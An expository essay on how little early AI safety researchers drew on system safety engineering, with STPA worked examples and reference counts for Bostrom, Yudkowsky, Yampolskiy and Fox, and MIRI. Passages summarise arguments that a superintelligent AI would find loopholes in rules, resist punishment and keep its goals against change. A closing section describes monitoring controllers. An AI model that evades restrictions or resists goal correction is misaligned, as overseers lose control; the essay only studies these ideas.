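# Disciplinary backgrounds and citation habits of early AI safety researchers

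## What safety engineers do, and what a reference list can show

AI safety is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. The field began to take shape in about 2000 among people who worried about machines far more capable than any that existed then. Most of its early researchers, those who wrote between roughly 2000 and 2022, came from philosophy, mathematics, machine learning or the rationalist community. That community is made up of readers and writers around the forum LessWrong who study reasoning, probability and decision-making. Few early researchers had trained in safety engineering, the profession that keeps the risk of accidents in aircraft, railways and chemical plants acceptably low.

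By 2000, safety engineers had spent half a century studying how to find out what a complicated machine might do wrong before anyone gets hurt. This sounds very similar to the AI researchers' problem, so it matters in practice whether they read the engineering literature. Those who did could start from its procedures, or explain why those procedures do not carry over to machines that learn. The others had to work the problem out from scratch, and risked using established engineering terms in a different sense.

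Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology thinks early AI safety researchers mostly did not read the safety engineering literature. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) wrote that AI research and policy had yet to absorb the lessons of system safety, the branch of safety engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators and organisations. Work under the name of "AI Safety" had largely looked at the AI's internal technical components. Dobbe bases this judgement on reading and offers no count to support it, but reference lists allow a rough check.

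### Where system safety came from

Engineers wrote about safe design long before safety engineering was a profession. Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, recounts in *Safety III* (2020) that a set of American standards from 1914 already required engineers to define a machine's hazards and then eliminate them by design. Her history is part of a long polemic against a rival theory of safety.

The specialised field grew out of American military aviation. Between 1952 and 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft in accidents that killed 8,547 people. Investigators blamed most of the accidents on pilots. Many aeronautical engineers disagreed and argued that designers had to build safety into an aircraft just as they built in stability and structural strength. Accidents with ballistic missiles could not be blamed on pilots, because the missiles had none. Their propellants were sometimes more lethal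 than the poison gases of the Second World War, and they often exploded. To save time, the Air Force built missiles and launch sites while it was still testing the missiles and training the launch crews. Every engineer was responsible for safety, so problems where subsystems met went unnoticed. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles exploded in their silos within 18 months of the missiles becoming operational. Fixing the faults that investigators then found would have cost so much that the Air Force retired the missile after less than two years, instead of the at least ten it had planned.

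Until then the routine had been "fly-fix-fly", which meant waiting for a crash, finding the cause, fixing it, and writing the fix into the standards. This can stop an accident from recurring but can't prevent the first one, and with nuclear warheads even one accident was unacceptable. In 1966 the Department of Defense issued a directive requiring a system safety programme on all development and modification contracts.

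The current American military standard, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, covers hardware and software from design to disposal. Its basic rule is to eliminate hazards where possible and minimise the risk from those that remain. According to *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), the standard offers a general method for identifying and classifying hazards but little detail on how to mitigate them. The paper proposes filling this gap by borrowing from a standard written for road vehicles.

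There is no single safety literature. Commercial aviation relies on fault-tolerant design and slow, conservative change. The nuclear industry puts a series of barriers around the fuel and calculates how likely they are to fail together. Chemical engineers use HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), in which a team goes through a plant item by item and asks what would happen if flow, pressure or temperature deviated from normal. Workplace safety, which covers things like hard hats and ladder rules, separated from all of these fields around the 1930s.

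Safety engineers also have no standard training. Leveson reports that universities usually teach safety as part of a particular engineering discipline and seldom as a separate subject. The Air Force wrote its System Safety Handbook of 2000 for practitioners of "varied education and experience backgrounds". Leveson had degrees in mathematics, management and computer science, and had just joined a computer science department when a safety engineer at Hughes Aircraft called about a torpedo project. The engineer wanted help with "software safety", a subject Leveson knew nothing about. In the preface to a 2011 book, Leveson dates a thirty-year career from that call. A mathematician or programmer could evidently enter the field through reading and practice, so the AI researchers' backgrounds alone do not show what they could have known about it.

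### The working vocabulary

In Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a loss is harm to something that stakeholders value, such as death or injury, damage, pollution, a failed mission or leaked data. A hazard is a state of the system that, together with the worst conditions around it, will lead to a loss. This definition makes a hazard something the designers can act on. The engineers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, and perhaps not the distance to the nearest city, but they can control whether radioactive material gets out, so the release is the hazard and the deaths downwind are the loss. "Brake failure" is not a hazard because it is a possible cause of one, and "aircraft in flight" is not a hazard because nobody wants to prevent it. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to keep the word "unsafe" out of the description of a hazard, because it doesn't specify what makes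 the state unsafe.

Hazard analysis is any set procedure for finding hazards and their causes before an accident happens. Two of the oldest kinds work in opposite directions. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which began in 1949 as a procedure for weapons systems, starts from the parts. The analyst lists every component, the ways each can fail, and how each failure would affect the system. For a valve, one line of the worksheet might give the failure as "stuck closed", the cause as dirt or corrosion, the effect as no water, and the severity as catastrophic.

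A fault tree starts from the disaster and works down. Bell Laboratories devised the technique in 1961 to study how a Minuteman missile might launch by accident. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, reproduces a small tree from the original study, about a hot-water tank that bursts. The tank bursts only if the relief valve fails to lift (event A) and the heating also fails to shut off. The heating stays on if the temperature device fails (B), or the controller fails (C), or the gas valve fails to close (D). If the failures are independent, the probability of a burst is

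P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C)) × (1 − P(D))]

With a chance of one in a thousand for each part, that comes to about three in a million. The tree also shows that money should go to the relief valve, because every route to a burst passes through it. The estimate assumes that the parts fail independently, which can be wrong. The space shuttle Challenger's booster joints had a primary and a backup O-ring (a rubber seal), which engineers originally treated as redundant, but cold weather stiffened both.

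A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Hazard analyses usually supply much of the evidence. Engineers making a safety case risk arguing towards a conclusion that somebody has already chosen. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, the accident report found that the people assuring the aircraft's safety had concentrated on showing that it was safe instead of looking for features that might make it unsafe. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* calls the Nimrod case "unfortunately typical".

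### Why a reliable system can be unsafe

Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) treats the assumption that reliability brings safety as one of the most widespread mistakes in engineering.

The standard counterexample is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced spurious signals in the leg sensors, as expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant touchdown, so they had written the software to shut off the descent engines on receiving them. It did so about 40 metres above the surface. The legs and the software both worked as specified. The fault was in the requirements, which nobody had checked against the behaviour of the legs.

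A chemical plant can likewise make its product reliably while poisoning the neighbourhood. An operator who ignores a written procedure is unreliable by definition, but operators have sometimes prevented accidents by doing so. Reliability and safety can also conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure, so the damage may be worse.

This limits what formal verification can show about safety. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a program or design meets a written specification. The lander's software could have been proved to meet its specification, and the lander would still have crashed. Dobbe makes a similar point about predictive policing. Developers can adjust a crime-prediction model until it satisfies a fairness metric. But if officers go on making more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police, those arrests become the data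 for the next version of the model, and no adjustment to the model itself can prevent that.

### A hazard analysis from start to finish

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to address accidents like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. It treats an accident as a failure of control, whether or not a part broke. Thomas demonstrates it on a train's automatic doors.

The analyst begins with the losses. A passenger may be injured by falling out of the train, by a closing door, or by being trapped aboard in an emergency. Three hazards correspond to them:

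- H-1: the doors close on a person in the doorway.
- H-2: the doors open while the train is moving or is not lined up with a platform.
- H-3: passengers or staff cannot get out in an emergency.

The control structure comes next. It is a diagram showing who or what commands what, and what information comes back. The labels in this diagram follow *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides on the same example.

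```
     Other inputs: train motion, train position, emergency signal
                               |
                               v
                       DOOR CONTROLLER
                |                            ^
     Commands:  |                            |  Feedback:
     open, stop opening,                     |  door position,
     close, stop closing                     |  obstruction
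                v                            |
          Door actuator                 Door sensors
                |                            ^
                +-----> PHYSICAL DOOR -------+
```

The controller contains what STPA calls a process model, which is its stored information about where the train is, whether it is moving, whether there is an emergency and whether somebody is in the doorway. The controller acts on this information, which may be wrong.

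The analyst then takes each command in turn and asks how it could lead to one of the hazards. There are four possibilities. The command may be missing, wrongly given, badly timed, or of the wrong duration. Thomas's results for the two main commands look like this in outline:

| Command | Missing | Wrongly given | Badly timed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Doors stay shut in an evacuation (H-3), or after closing on somebody (H-1) | Doors open on a moving train or away from a platform (H-2) | Doors open late in an emergency (H-3) | Doors stop opening too soon in an emergency (H-3) |
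| Close | Doors stay open as the train leaves (H-2) | Doors close on a person (H-1) or during an evacuation (H-3) | Doors close before passengers have finished boarding (H-1), or only after the train has started (H-2) | Doors stop before they are fully shut (H-2) |

Thomas considers and rejects an entry for doors that stay shut at an ordinary stop. Passengers miss their station, but the analysis does not mark this as hazardous because inconvenience is not on the list of losses. Anyone who disagrees can see where to object and can change the list.

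Most of these commands are dangerous only in some circumstances, so Thomas lists the circumstances. For the open command there are three variables (motion, emergency, position) with two values each, which makes eight combinations. The slides add "unknown" as a third value for each variable, which makes 27 combinations and means the designer also has to decide what the doors should do when the controller cannot tell whether the train is moving.

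The same bookkeeping allows a check for contradictions. Let HP(H, S, CA, C) be true when controller S causes hazard H by giving command CA in context C, and let HNP(H, S, CA, C) be true when it causes H by withholding that command. A safe set of requirements exists only if, for every pair of hazards H1 and H2 and for every controller, command and context,

HP(H1, S, CA, C) ⇒ ¬HNP(H2, S, CA, C)

There must be no situation in which opening the doors and keeping them shut are both hazardous. A fire on a moving train seems to be such a situation. In the table, Thomas avoids the contradiction by explicitly assuming that passengers can walk through to the next carriage. Without that assumption, the check fails, and somebody has to redesign the train because no door software can fix the problem.

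The last step is to find causes. Suppose that the controller orders the doors to close while a person is in the doorway. Its process model may show the doorway as clear because the obstruction sensor failed, because the sensor's signal arrived late or corrupted, or because the designers never provided such a signal. An FMEA of the door's parts would catch the failed sensor, but it would not list a sensor that was never installed. The analyst also looks for cases in which the command was right but the doors did not respond, for instance because the actuator lost power during an evacuation. Each finding becomes a requirement on the design. The simplest is that the controller must not give the close command while a person is in the doorway.

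Thomas admits that a result like this is fairly obvious and hardly needs a formal method. The case for STPA rests on larger systems, such as spacecraft and missile defence, where Thomas reports that it found safety requirements that normal development had never considered. The size of its advantage over older techniques is less certain than its creators have sometimes suggested. Leveson and Thomas wrote in 2018 that in every comparison STPA had found all the causal scenarios that the traditional methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. By 2026 Leveson was more cautious, at least about HAZOP, saying that very few scientific comparisons existed and that the published ones had methodological weaknesses. The comparison Leveson rates highest, from 2022, looked at a fertiliser plant where an experienced team had carried out a HAZOP before operation began and an incident had later occurred.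 A separate team of experienced STPA analysts then studied the same system without knowing about the incident. The HAZOP had produced 436 actions but missed a requirement on a gas valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. That is a significant omission, but the evidence comes from a single plant and from the account of Leveson, who invented STPA.

Traditional hazard analyses such as FMEA need a fairly detailed design, but STPA can begin with one controller, one command and one thing to be controlled. Researchers writing about AI systems that did not yet exist therefore had a good reason not to carry out an FMEA. The lack of a design was a weaker reason not to try STPA, at least after Leveson's 2011 book explained the method at length.

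### Three levels of borrowing

A paper can use the word "hazard" about AI without doing a hazard analysis. The train-door analysis produces a list of losses, a diagram, a table that a critic can check for empty cells, and a written assumption about walking between carriages. Other people can check these, repeat the analysis and compare results. Readers can therefore sort borrowings from safety engineering into three levels, each with a visible sign in the paper.

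At the lightest level, an author uses a word such as "accident", "failure mode" or "safety-critical" without citing any work of safety engineering. The author may have taken the word from ordinary English or from a colleague. A citation is stronger evidence, because it shows that the author at least knew the work existed. It proves little more than that, since people cite books they have not read and learn from others without citing them. At the deepest level, the author carries out a safety engineering procedure and reports the result, such as a worksheet, a fault tree or a table of unsafe control actions. Researchers have applied STPA to advanced AI in this way only since about 2023.

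Researchers borrow a concept when they use a word or idea without the procedure that goes with it, and they borrow a method when they carry out the procedure and report the results. Concepts are still worth borrowing, since a theorist who adopts the distinction between hazard and loss may think more clearly without ever filling in a table. But without reported results, readers have to trust that this thinking took place.

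For the middle level, the citation, there is a simple tool. A reference count sorts the works that a text cites by field, to show which literatures its author drew on. Seven classes cover the early AI safety texts:

- machine learning and AI;
- mathematics, logic and decision theory, the study of rational choice;
- philosophy, ethics and futurism;
- the community's own reports and posts, including those on LessWrong;
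- software verification and dependability, the study of how to make programs correct and keep computer systems running;
- system safety and accident research, which takes in hazard analysis, accident investigation and the study of organisations that run dangerous technology;
- other.

The line between software verification and system safety needs the most care, because both literatures use the word "safety" and discuss critical systems. The Mars Polar Lander shows why they should be kept separate. Verification can establish whether the engine-control program met its specification. Whether that specification would land the spacecraft intact is a question for system safety, and an author can read a great deal about verification without encountering it.

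## Philosophers, futurists and rationalists, 2000–2012

Around April 2012, a member of LessWrong posted *AI risk bibliography (draft)*, a list of 82 works containing extended analysis of the risk from AI, and asked readers what was missing. The oldest was an 1863 newspaper article by the novelist Samuel Butler, "Darwin among the machines", but 68 of the 82 dated from 2000 or later. Four people, Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Ben Goertzel and John Storrs Hall, had written or co-written 23 of them.

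No title on the list concerns hazard analysis or accident investigation. That proves little, because the compiler included only works about AI risk and would have left out a textbook on fault trees. The list is better evidence of who was writing about AI risk. Most of the authors were philosophers, computer scientists or futurists (people who speculate about the long-term course of technology).

### Nick Bostrom and the study of extinction

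Bostrom had the most conventional academic training of the founders. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a degree in philosophy, mathematics, mathematical logic and artificial intelligence from Gothenburg, a master's in philosophy and physics from Stockholm, a thesis in computational neuroscience at King's College London, and a doctorate in philosophy from the London School of Economics, finished in 2000. After lecturing at Yale for two years, he moved to Oxford, and in 2005 he became the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. He had a broad scientific education, but no engineering degree and no job in industry.

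Much of Bostrom's early work was in anthropics, the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist to observe anything. It bears directly on how to estimate the risk of a disaster. Suppose that in some past period a catastrophe had probability P, and that humanity would have survived it with probability Q. The chance that the catastrophe happened and left survivors is PQ, and the chance that it never happened is 1 − P. Among the histories in which somebody is left to look back, the share that contain the catastrophe is therefore

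PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

In 2010, Bostrom, Milan Ćirković and Anders Sandberg published "Anthropic Shadow", a paper on why survivors underestimate the risk of catastrophes that could have killed them. If a catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening and people had a 10% chance of surviving it, only one in eleven surviving populations would have it in their past. Survivors who judged the danger by their own history would therefore put it at about 9%. The paper appeared in *Risk Analysis*, a journal for professional risk assessors, so the Oxford group did have some contact with their field.

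Philosophers who studied extinction had a good reason, based on anthropics, to distrust accident records. The US Air Force could learn from its crashes, but nobody would be left to investigate human extinction. Missile engineers had turned to system safety because they faced a milder form of this problem with nuclear warheads. So the premise that extinction permits no second try could have led Bostrom to the engineers' literature as easily as away from it.

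The University of Oxford's *Professor Nick Bostrom* lists five main areas of work, including existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) and the implications for global strategy of consequentialism, the ethical view that actions should be judged by their results. If the future could hold an enormous number of people, a consequentialist will care far more about extinction than about any accident that humanity survives. From that standpoint, an air crash looks like a poor model for AI risk, although most of the procedures that prevent air crashes would work the same way however many lives were at stake.

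Bostrom did use the engineers' word "hazard", in the subtitle of a 2002 paper on existential risks ("human extinction scenarios and related hazards") and in a 2011 paper on "information hazards", the harm that knowledge can do. He used it in the ordinary English sense of a source of danger, so it is not a sign of hazard analysis. In Leveson and Thomas's vocabulary, extinction would be a loss, not a hazard.

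### Eliezer Yudkowsky and the ideal reasoner

Yudkowsky was largely self-taught and, according to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, never attended college. His own essays fit this account. In one, he recalls an earnest person telling him that he was really bright and "ought to go to college".

Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit in California, on what it called Friendly AI, meaning AI with goals that are good for people. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, around the time its staff began to read about safety-critical systems.

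Critics often told Yudkowsky to come back with a doctorate. In *Is That Your True Rejection?*, he replied that this was rarely their real objection and that a doctorate would not change their minds. His example was Eric Drexler, who had proposed building machines atom by atom. When people asked for technical details and a PhD, Drexler spent six years on the details and earned the PhD under the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. As far as Yudkowsky knew, none of them changed their minds. The institute had likewise appointed a professor, Ben Goertzel, as director of research and found that it made no difference to its credibility.

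Yudkowsky had little regard for credentials. A blog post, *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017), quotes a 2003 page on which Yudkowsky, then 24, sought programmers to help build an AI. Applicants needed programming ability and a record of sustained output, and some knowledge of cognitive science would help. Yudkowsky was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful". Asked about the page in 2017, Yudkowsky compared it to an old scientific paper whose conclusions no longer look good, and did not retract it. People who valued a doctorate in AI so little were unlikely to seek out specialists in fields such as aircraft certification.

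Yudkowsky read probability theory, the psychology of judgement and decision theory. In *The Level Above Mine*, Yudkowsky held up the physicist E. T. Jaynes as a model. Jaynes's *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* treats probability as a kind of logic, in which a reasoner revises degrees of belief by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Yudkowsky hoped to master AI and "reflectivity", which concerns systems that reason about themselves, as thoroughly as Jaynes had mastered probability, and admitted to being nowhere near that level. Yudkowsky's main worry in the essay was having spent too much time on raising money and on "non-mathy ideas", when studying mathematics full-time might have been better.

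The psychology concerned cognitive biases, the systematic errors people make when judging probabilities and risks. Cato Unbound's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* mentions two chapters that Yudkowsky contributed to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited. One is about biases in judging global risks and the other about AI.

These interests fit together because Yudkowsky expected machines that would reason far better than people. Probability theory and decision theory describe how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make choices, and the psychology of bias describes how people will go wrong when they try to predict its behavior. But nobody had a design detailed enough for an FMEA, and Leveson's book on STPA did not appear until 2011.

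### Who read LessWrong

Yudkowsky explained all this in the Sequences, a long series of essays that became the core reading of LessWrong. The forum's surveys give some idea of who its readers were. Screwtape (2024), in *2023 Survey Results*, lists 166 responses for 2009, 1,090 for 2011 and 1,195 for 2012. Not all of these people took part in discussions. Alexander pointed out in *2011 Survey Results* that the 2011 answers could prove this participation for only 519 respondents, who had posted on the site.

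The 2012 survey asked about professions. These were the eight most common specific answers:

| Profession | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing (practical) | 344 | 29.0% |
| Mathematics | 109 | 9.2% |
| Engineering | 98 | 8.3% |
| Computing (academic) | 72 | 6.1% |
| Physics | 66 | 5.6% |
| Finance and economics | 65 | 5.5% |
| Computing (AI) | 39 | 3.3% |
| Philosophy | 36 | 3.0% |

Various kinds of computing accounted for 38% of respondents. Engineers outnumbered people in AI by more than two to one and philosophers by nearly three to one. The results don't list safety engineers separately, so the 98 engineers may have included a few or none. About 41% of respondents were students and the average age was 28, so for many the "profession" must have been a field of study. A 22-year-old engineering student would probably not yet have worked on a safety case.

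The survey describes the audience from which the field could draw, rather than AI safety researchers themselves. Nearly half of the respondents only read the site and never posted. When asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100, 160 chose AI, fewer than chose an engineered pandemic or environmental collapse. Engineers were more common than philosophers among the respondents, so a complete absence of engineers does not explain why safety engineering was missing from the reading list.

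The readers did share a body of text. Of the respondents, 509 (43%) said they had read about three-quarters of the Sequences or more. In the survey, they also tried out what they had read by taking what psychologists call a calibration test. They had to guess within 20 years when Thomas Bayes, the clergyman after whom Bayesian probability is named, was born, and state how confident they were. A well-calibrated group that is 50% confident should be right about half the time, but the 118 people who put their confidence at around 50% were right 17% of the time. The survey's organiser published the result and called it atrocious. One question is a weak test, but the community had borrowed a method from psychology and not just a concept.

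### What happens when posts cite posts

Academic authors have to show referees how their work relates to earlier work, but people who write forum posts don't. They typically support a claim with a link, often to another post, which contains more links of the same kind.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, wrote in *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia* (2012) that the Sequences agreed closely with earlier academic work but did not show it, because Yudkowsky cited few sources and preferred to work out much of philosophy alone. Muehlhauser predicted that some readers would think LessWrong's views more parochial than they were, that others would overestimate the Sequences' originality, and that readers who wanted to pursue a topic would have more trouble finding the relevant research.

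The last of these effects matters most for safety engineering. When a forum post about overconfidence cites a psychologist, readers can look up the psychologist and find a whole discipline, but when it cites another post, they may never find a source outside the forum. An idea from an engineering book could therefore reach hundreds of readers who never learn that the book exists. Forum writers may also know work that they do not cite, so reference counts are a less reliable guide to what they know than to what journal authors know.

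The draft bibliography shows how much of the literature was informal. More than a quarter of its 82 entries are Singularity Institute publications (eight), unpublished manuscripts (four) or works that were still forthcoming (ten). Such works can be as good as journal articles, and circulating them early made sense for a tiny field that few journals would publish. But a referee from another discipline, who might have asked why a paper did not mention fault trees, would seldom have reviewed the institute's work.

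### Yampolskiy and Fox's new science

*Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2012), the last entry in the bibliography, has the title that most suggests safety engineers' influence. It appeared in *Topoi*, a philosophy journal, and proposed a field that Yampolskiy and Fox named "AI Safety Engineering". They used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean machines of roughly human ability or above.

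Joshua Fox was a research associate of the Singularity Institute. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, seems from his earlier publications to have come to the subject from computer security. A 2008 paper with Venu Govindaraju was about recognising malicious software agents by their behaviour, as security systems recognise people by theirs. Other papers dealt with identifying avatars in virtual worlds and with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. Security researchers assume an intelligent opponent looking for a weak point, while safety engineers usually study accidents. Somebody who expects a machine to look for ways around its restrictions will therefore find the security literature more useful.

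The paper has 89 references. Sorted into the seven classes, they look like this:

| Class | References | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy, ethics and futurism | 47 | Machine ethics (26 items), Hobbes, Ray Kurzweil |
| The community's own work | 24 | Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the authors' other papers |
| Machine learning and AI | 7 | Marcus Hutter's theory of universal AI |
| Software verification and dependability | 3 | Diana Spears on adaptive agents |
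| Mathematics, logic and decision theory | 0 | |
| System safety and accident research | 0 | |
| Other | 8 | Biometrics, rules for genetic engineering |

Some of these placements are debatable. For example, Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* counts here as philosophy but also deals with decision theory. However, no reasonable reclassification would put anything in the system safety row.

The nearest thing is a 2006 chapter by Spears, "Assuring the behavior of adaptive agents", in a NASA series on systems and software engineering. It belongs with work on verification, as do two earlier papers by Spears. Yampolskiy and Fox cite all three in one sentence, as evidence that some work on making AI safe had already begun, but do not describe what Spears did.

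The community's 24 items show forum habits carried over into a journal. Five are blog posts, web pages or messages to a mailing list, and another five were still forthcoming. The authors clearly knew Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, but they cited a video of Yudkowsky's talk at the Singularity Summit for it instead of a logic textbook.

Machine ethics, the study of how to give machines moral principles, is the largest group on the list, and the authors cite much of it in order to reject it. They complain that most papers in the field only debate which school of human ethics to install, such as Kantian or utilitarian. A long list of citations can therefore reflect an argument with a field as well as a debt to it. Here the authors are mainly arguing with ethicists, and they give no sign of having considered and rejected the work of safety engineers.

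They argue against machine ethics on the grounds that fixed rules will not restrain a machine much more intelligent than the people who wrote them, because it can find loopholes. Rewards and punishments will not work either, since a machine far more powerful than people can resist punishment and does not need anything they offer. High intelligence does not bring good values, because an extremely intelligent system could in principle pursue almost any goal. They conclude that the only remaining option is to give the machine the right goals from the start.

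Yampolskiy and Fox expect an AGI to redesign itself, or to design its successors, over perhaps thousands of generations, so its goals have to last. There is some reason to think that it would try to keep them. Following Bostrom and Yudkowsky, they compare it to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not want people killed. But they would prefer a proof, and ideally every generation would supply one for itself and its next upgrade. On their account, Löb's theorem shows that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that it is sound, so an AI may be unable to prove that a successor using the same reasoning is safe. They call safety mechanisms for self-improving systems the "grand challenge" of the new field.

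Yampolskiy and Fox write that a trained "AI safety engineer" would know the design of the AI and the environment in which it is kept, and would follow the latest machine ethics as it applies to generally capable AIs. They suggest further training in "artimetrics", the identification of software agents and robots for security purposes, which Yampolskiy had helped to name in 2008. They also call for decision theorists, neuroscientists and computer scientists, "among other specialists". They don't mention hazard analysis or experience with dangerous technology in either description, though "other specialists" could in theory include safety engineers.

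The authors had a serious reason to present AI safety engineering as a new science. It was meant for machines unlike any in existence. Equipment such as relief valves and train doors does not try to outwit its installers or design its own replacement. A fault tree that treats failures as independent is little use against a machine that can look for the one combination of failures its designers missed.

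Even so, they independently reached ideas that safety engineers already had. They warn, citing Yudkowsky, that a machine built to maximise happiness might electrically stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains. Such a machine would be doing exactly what its designers specified, so the fault would lie in the requirements, as it did with the software that shut off the Mars Polar Lander's engines. They also worry that a hardware defect or a short circuit could alter some component of an AI after its design is complete. Engineers routinely list failures of this kind in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), but they cite nothing for the point and don't develop it.

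Yampolskiy and Fox wanted review boards to examine proposals for AI research and restrict any that might lead to AGI. They modelled these boards on those in medical research, and cited the rules for containing biohazards that biologists drew up at the Asilomar conference in 1975. They borrowed here from medicine and biology, but not from engineering. Engineers had been studying how organisations build dangerous machines since the Atlas missiles exploded in their silos. A review board for AI could have used what they learned, because a machine's novelty or intelligence has no bearing on the people who build it.

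## Mathematicians read the safety-critical literature, 2013–2015

About a year after Yampolskiy and Fox proposed their new science, MIRI began to read what the builders of safety-critical systems had written, and to interview some of them. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, did much of this work. *Luke Muehlhauser* (Danaylov, 2012) had introduced him as a young author of many articles on AI safety who had no university degree. He was reading on behalf of mathematicians, whom MIRI was recruiting because it had concluded that making AI safe was, at that stage, mostly a mathematical problem.

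At least one group of early AI safety researchers knew that engineers had worked on something similar. They used some parts of that work but not others.

### Machines that people can inspect

MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, which Muehlhauser wrote in August 2013, summarises a common view about reliability. Testing a system from the outside, as a "black box", gives some confidence that it will behave as intended. If people can also see how the system works, they can check its reliability in other ways, but the most capable AI methods tend to be the least transparent.

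Muehlhauser took this view mainly from people who had tried to use AI where mistakes are dangerous. Nusser (2009) reported that experts in such fields distrust neural networks even when the networks do very well on the available data, because nobody can show that they will do well on every possible input. Kurd (2005) explained that looking inside a network doesn't help much because its behaviour is spread over many numerical weights, each of which means almost nothing to an observer. A programmer can read a train-door controller's rule about people in the doorway, but a network trained on film of doorways might pass all the same tests without containing any line identifiable as the rule.

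Logical methods, in which programmers write down what the system knows as explicit statements, are at the other extreme. They are the easiest to inspect, and some allow formal verification, which engineers had already applied to flight controls, railway controls and pacemakers. Muehlhauser suggested investing disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways of making opaque ones clearer. The preference lasted at MIRI, whose research page *Aligning advanced AI with human interests* rates a mathematical equation defining general intelligence above "an impressive but poorly-understood code kludge". AI developers instead built ever larger neural networks.

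Muehlhauser also quoted at length from John Fox, a researcher in medical AI (not the Joshua Fox who wrote with Yampolskiy). In the preface to their 2000 book on AI in hazardous applications, Fox and Subrata Das called for an explicit "safety culture" in the field. In a 1993 paper, Fox considered combining hazard analysis, formal verification, rigorous testing and fault-tolerant design. He thought the combination would help, but that all four methods rely on designers to predict the circumstances in which people will use the system, and no design team can foresee them all.

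Fox's point is an early form of the argument that ordinary safety methods do not fit advanced AI. The argument is good, but it counts against proof as much as against hazard analysis. A proof covers only the conditions in its specification, and hazard analysis is one way to find out what those conditions should be. A reader who accepted Fox's point would have had reason to use both methods cautiously, but not to drop only one. Muehlhauser quoted Fox to show the limits of formal methods, and the sentence that mentions hazard analysis is in a footnote.

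The suggestions for further reading follow the same pattern. Five items cover formal methods for AI safety, including a 1989 report by Rushby and Whitehurst and the 2006 chapter by Diana Spears that Yampolskiy and Fox had cited. Three cover safety engineering more generally, and Yampolskiy wrote or co-wrote two of those.

One of Muehlhauser's closing questions was how much transparency depends on the user interface. In a footnote he called an aside, he mentioned Iran Air Flight 655, which American forces shot down partly because the display of a warship's missile system was unclear. System safety engineers study accidents like this one, in which people and equipment together produce a result that neither would have produced alone.

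### What the experts told MIRI

Muehlhauser also published a long series of interviews on MIRI's blog. Many of the guests worked on proving properties of software. They included André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon, who studies the logic of computers that control physical machinery; Robert Constable, who headed a group at Cornell working on automated reasoning and software verification; and Kathleen Fisher, who managed research on high-assurance systems at DARPA, the American military research agency.

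Gerwin Klein had led one of the best-known projects of this kind. In 2009, his team in Australia completed the first machine-checked proof that a general-purpose microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, meets its specification. The microkernel, seL4, had about 10,000 lines of code, compared with a few million for Linux. Klein told MIRI in February 2014 that a similar proof for software not designed with verification in mind would be much more expensive and probably not worth attempting. If the proof reveals a serious flaw in a finished product, it may be too late to fix it.

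Designers can also arrange a system so that there is less to prove. Klein's example was a device that keeps a log no other program may overwrite. Designers can put a small filter between the programs and the disk that blocks any attempt to write to the log. They then have to prove only that the filter works, which is much easier than proving that every program on the device never overwrites the log.

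Klein was clear about what proof cannot do, and recommended a paper on the subject by John Rushby of SRI International, *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*. Rushby separates doubt about whether a system is correct from doubt about the world it works in. A simple formula shows why this matters. Let p be the probability that the design is perfect, w the probability that even a perfect system fails (because a part overheats, say), and f the probability that a flawed one fails. The chance of failure is then

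p × w + (1 − p) × f

Verification raises p but doesn't change w. If w is 0.1% and f is 10%, raising p from 50% to 99% cuts the chance of failure from about 5% to 0.2%. If the surroundings are so erratic that w is 50% and f is 60%, the same improvement in p only cuts it from 55% to 50.1%.

Muehlhauser asked how to get high assurance from very autonomous machines. Klein suggested a simplex architecture, which pairs a complicated controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers can. The simple controller monitors the vehicle and takes over if it leaves its safe limits. A drone might then fly home or land in a clear spot. Klein thought this would not work for everything. He said of a system capable of truly unexpected behaviour that "by definition you cannot verify that it is safe", and thought people would have to deal with it more as they deal with other people than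 with machines.

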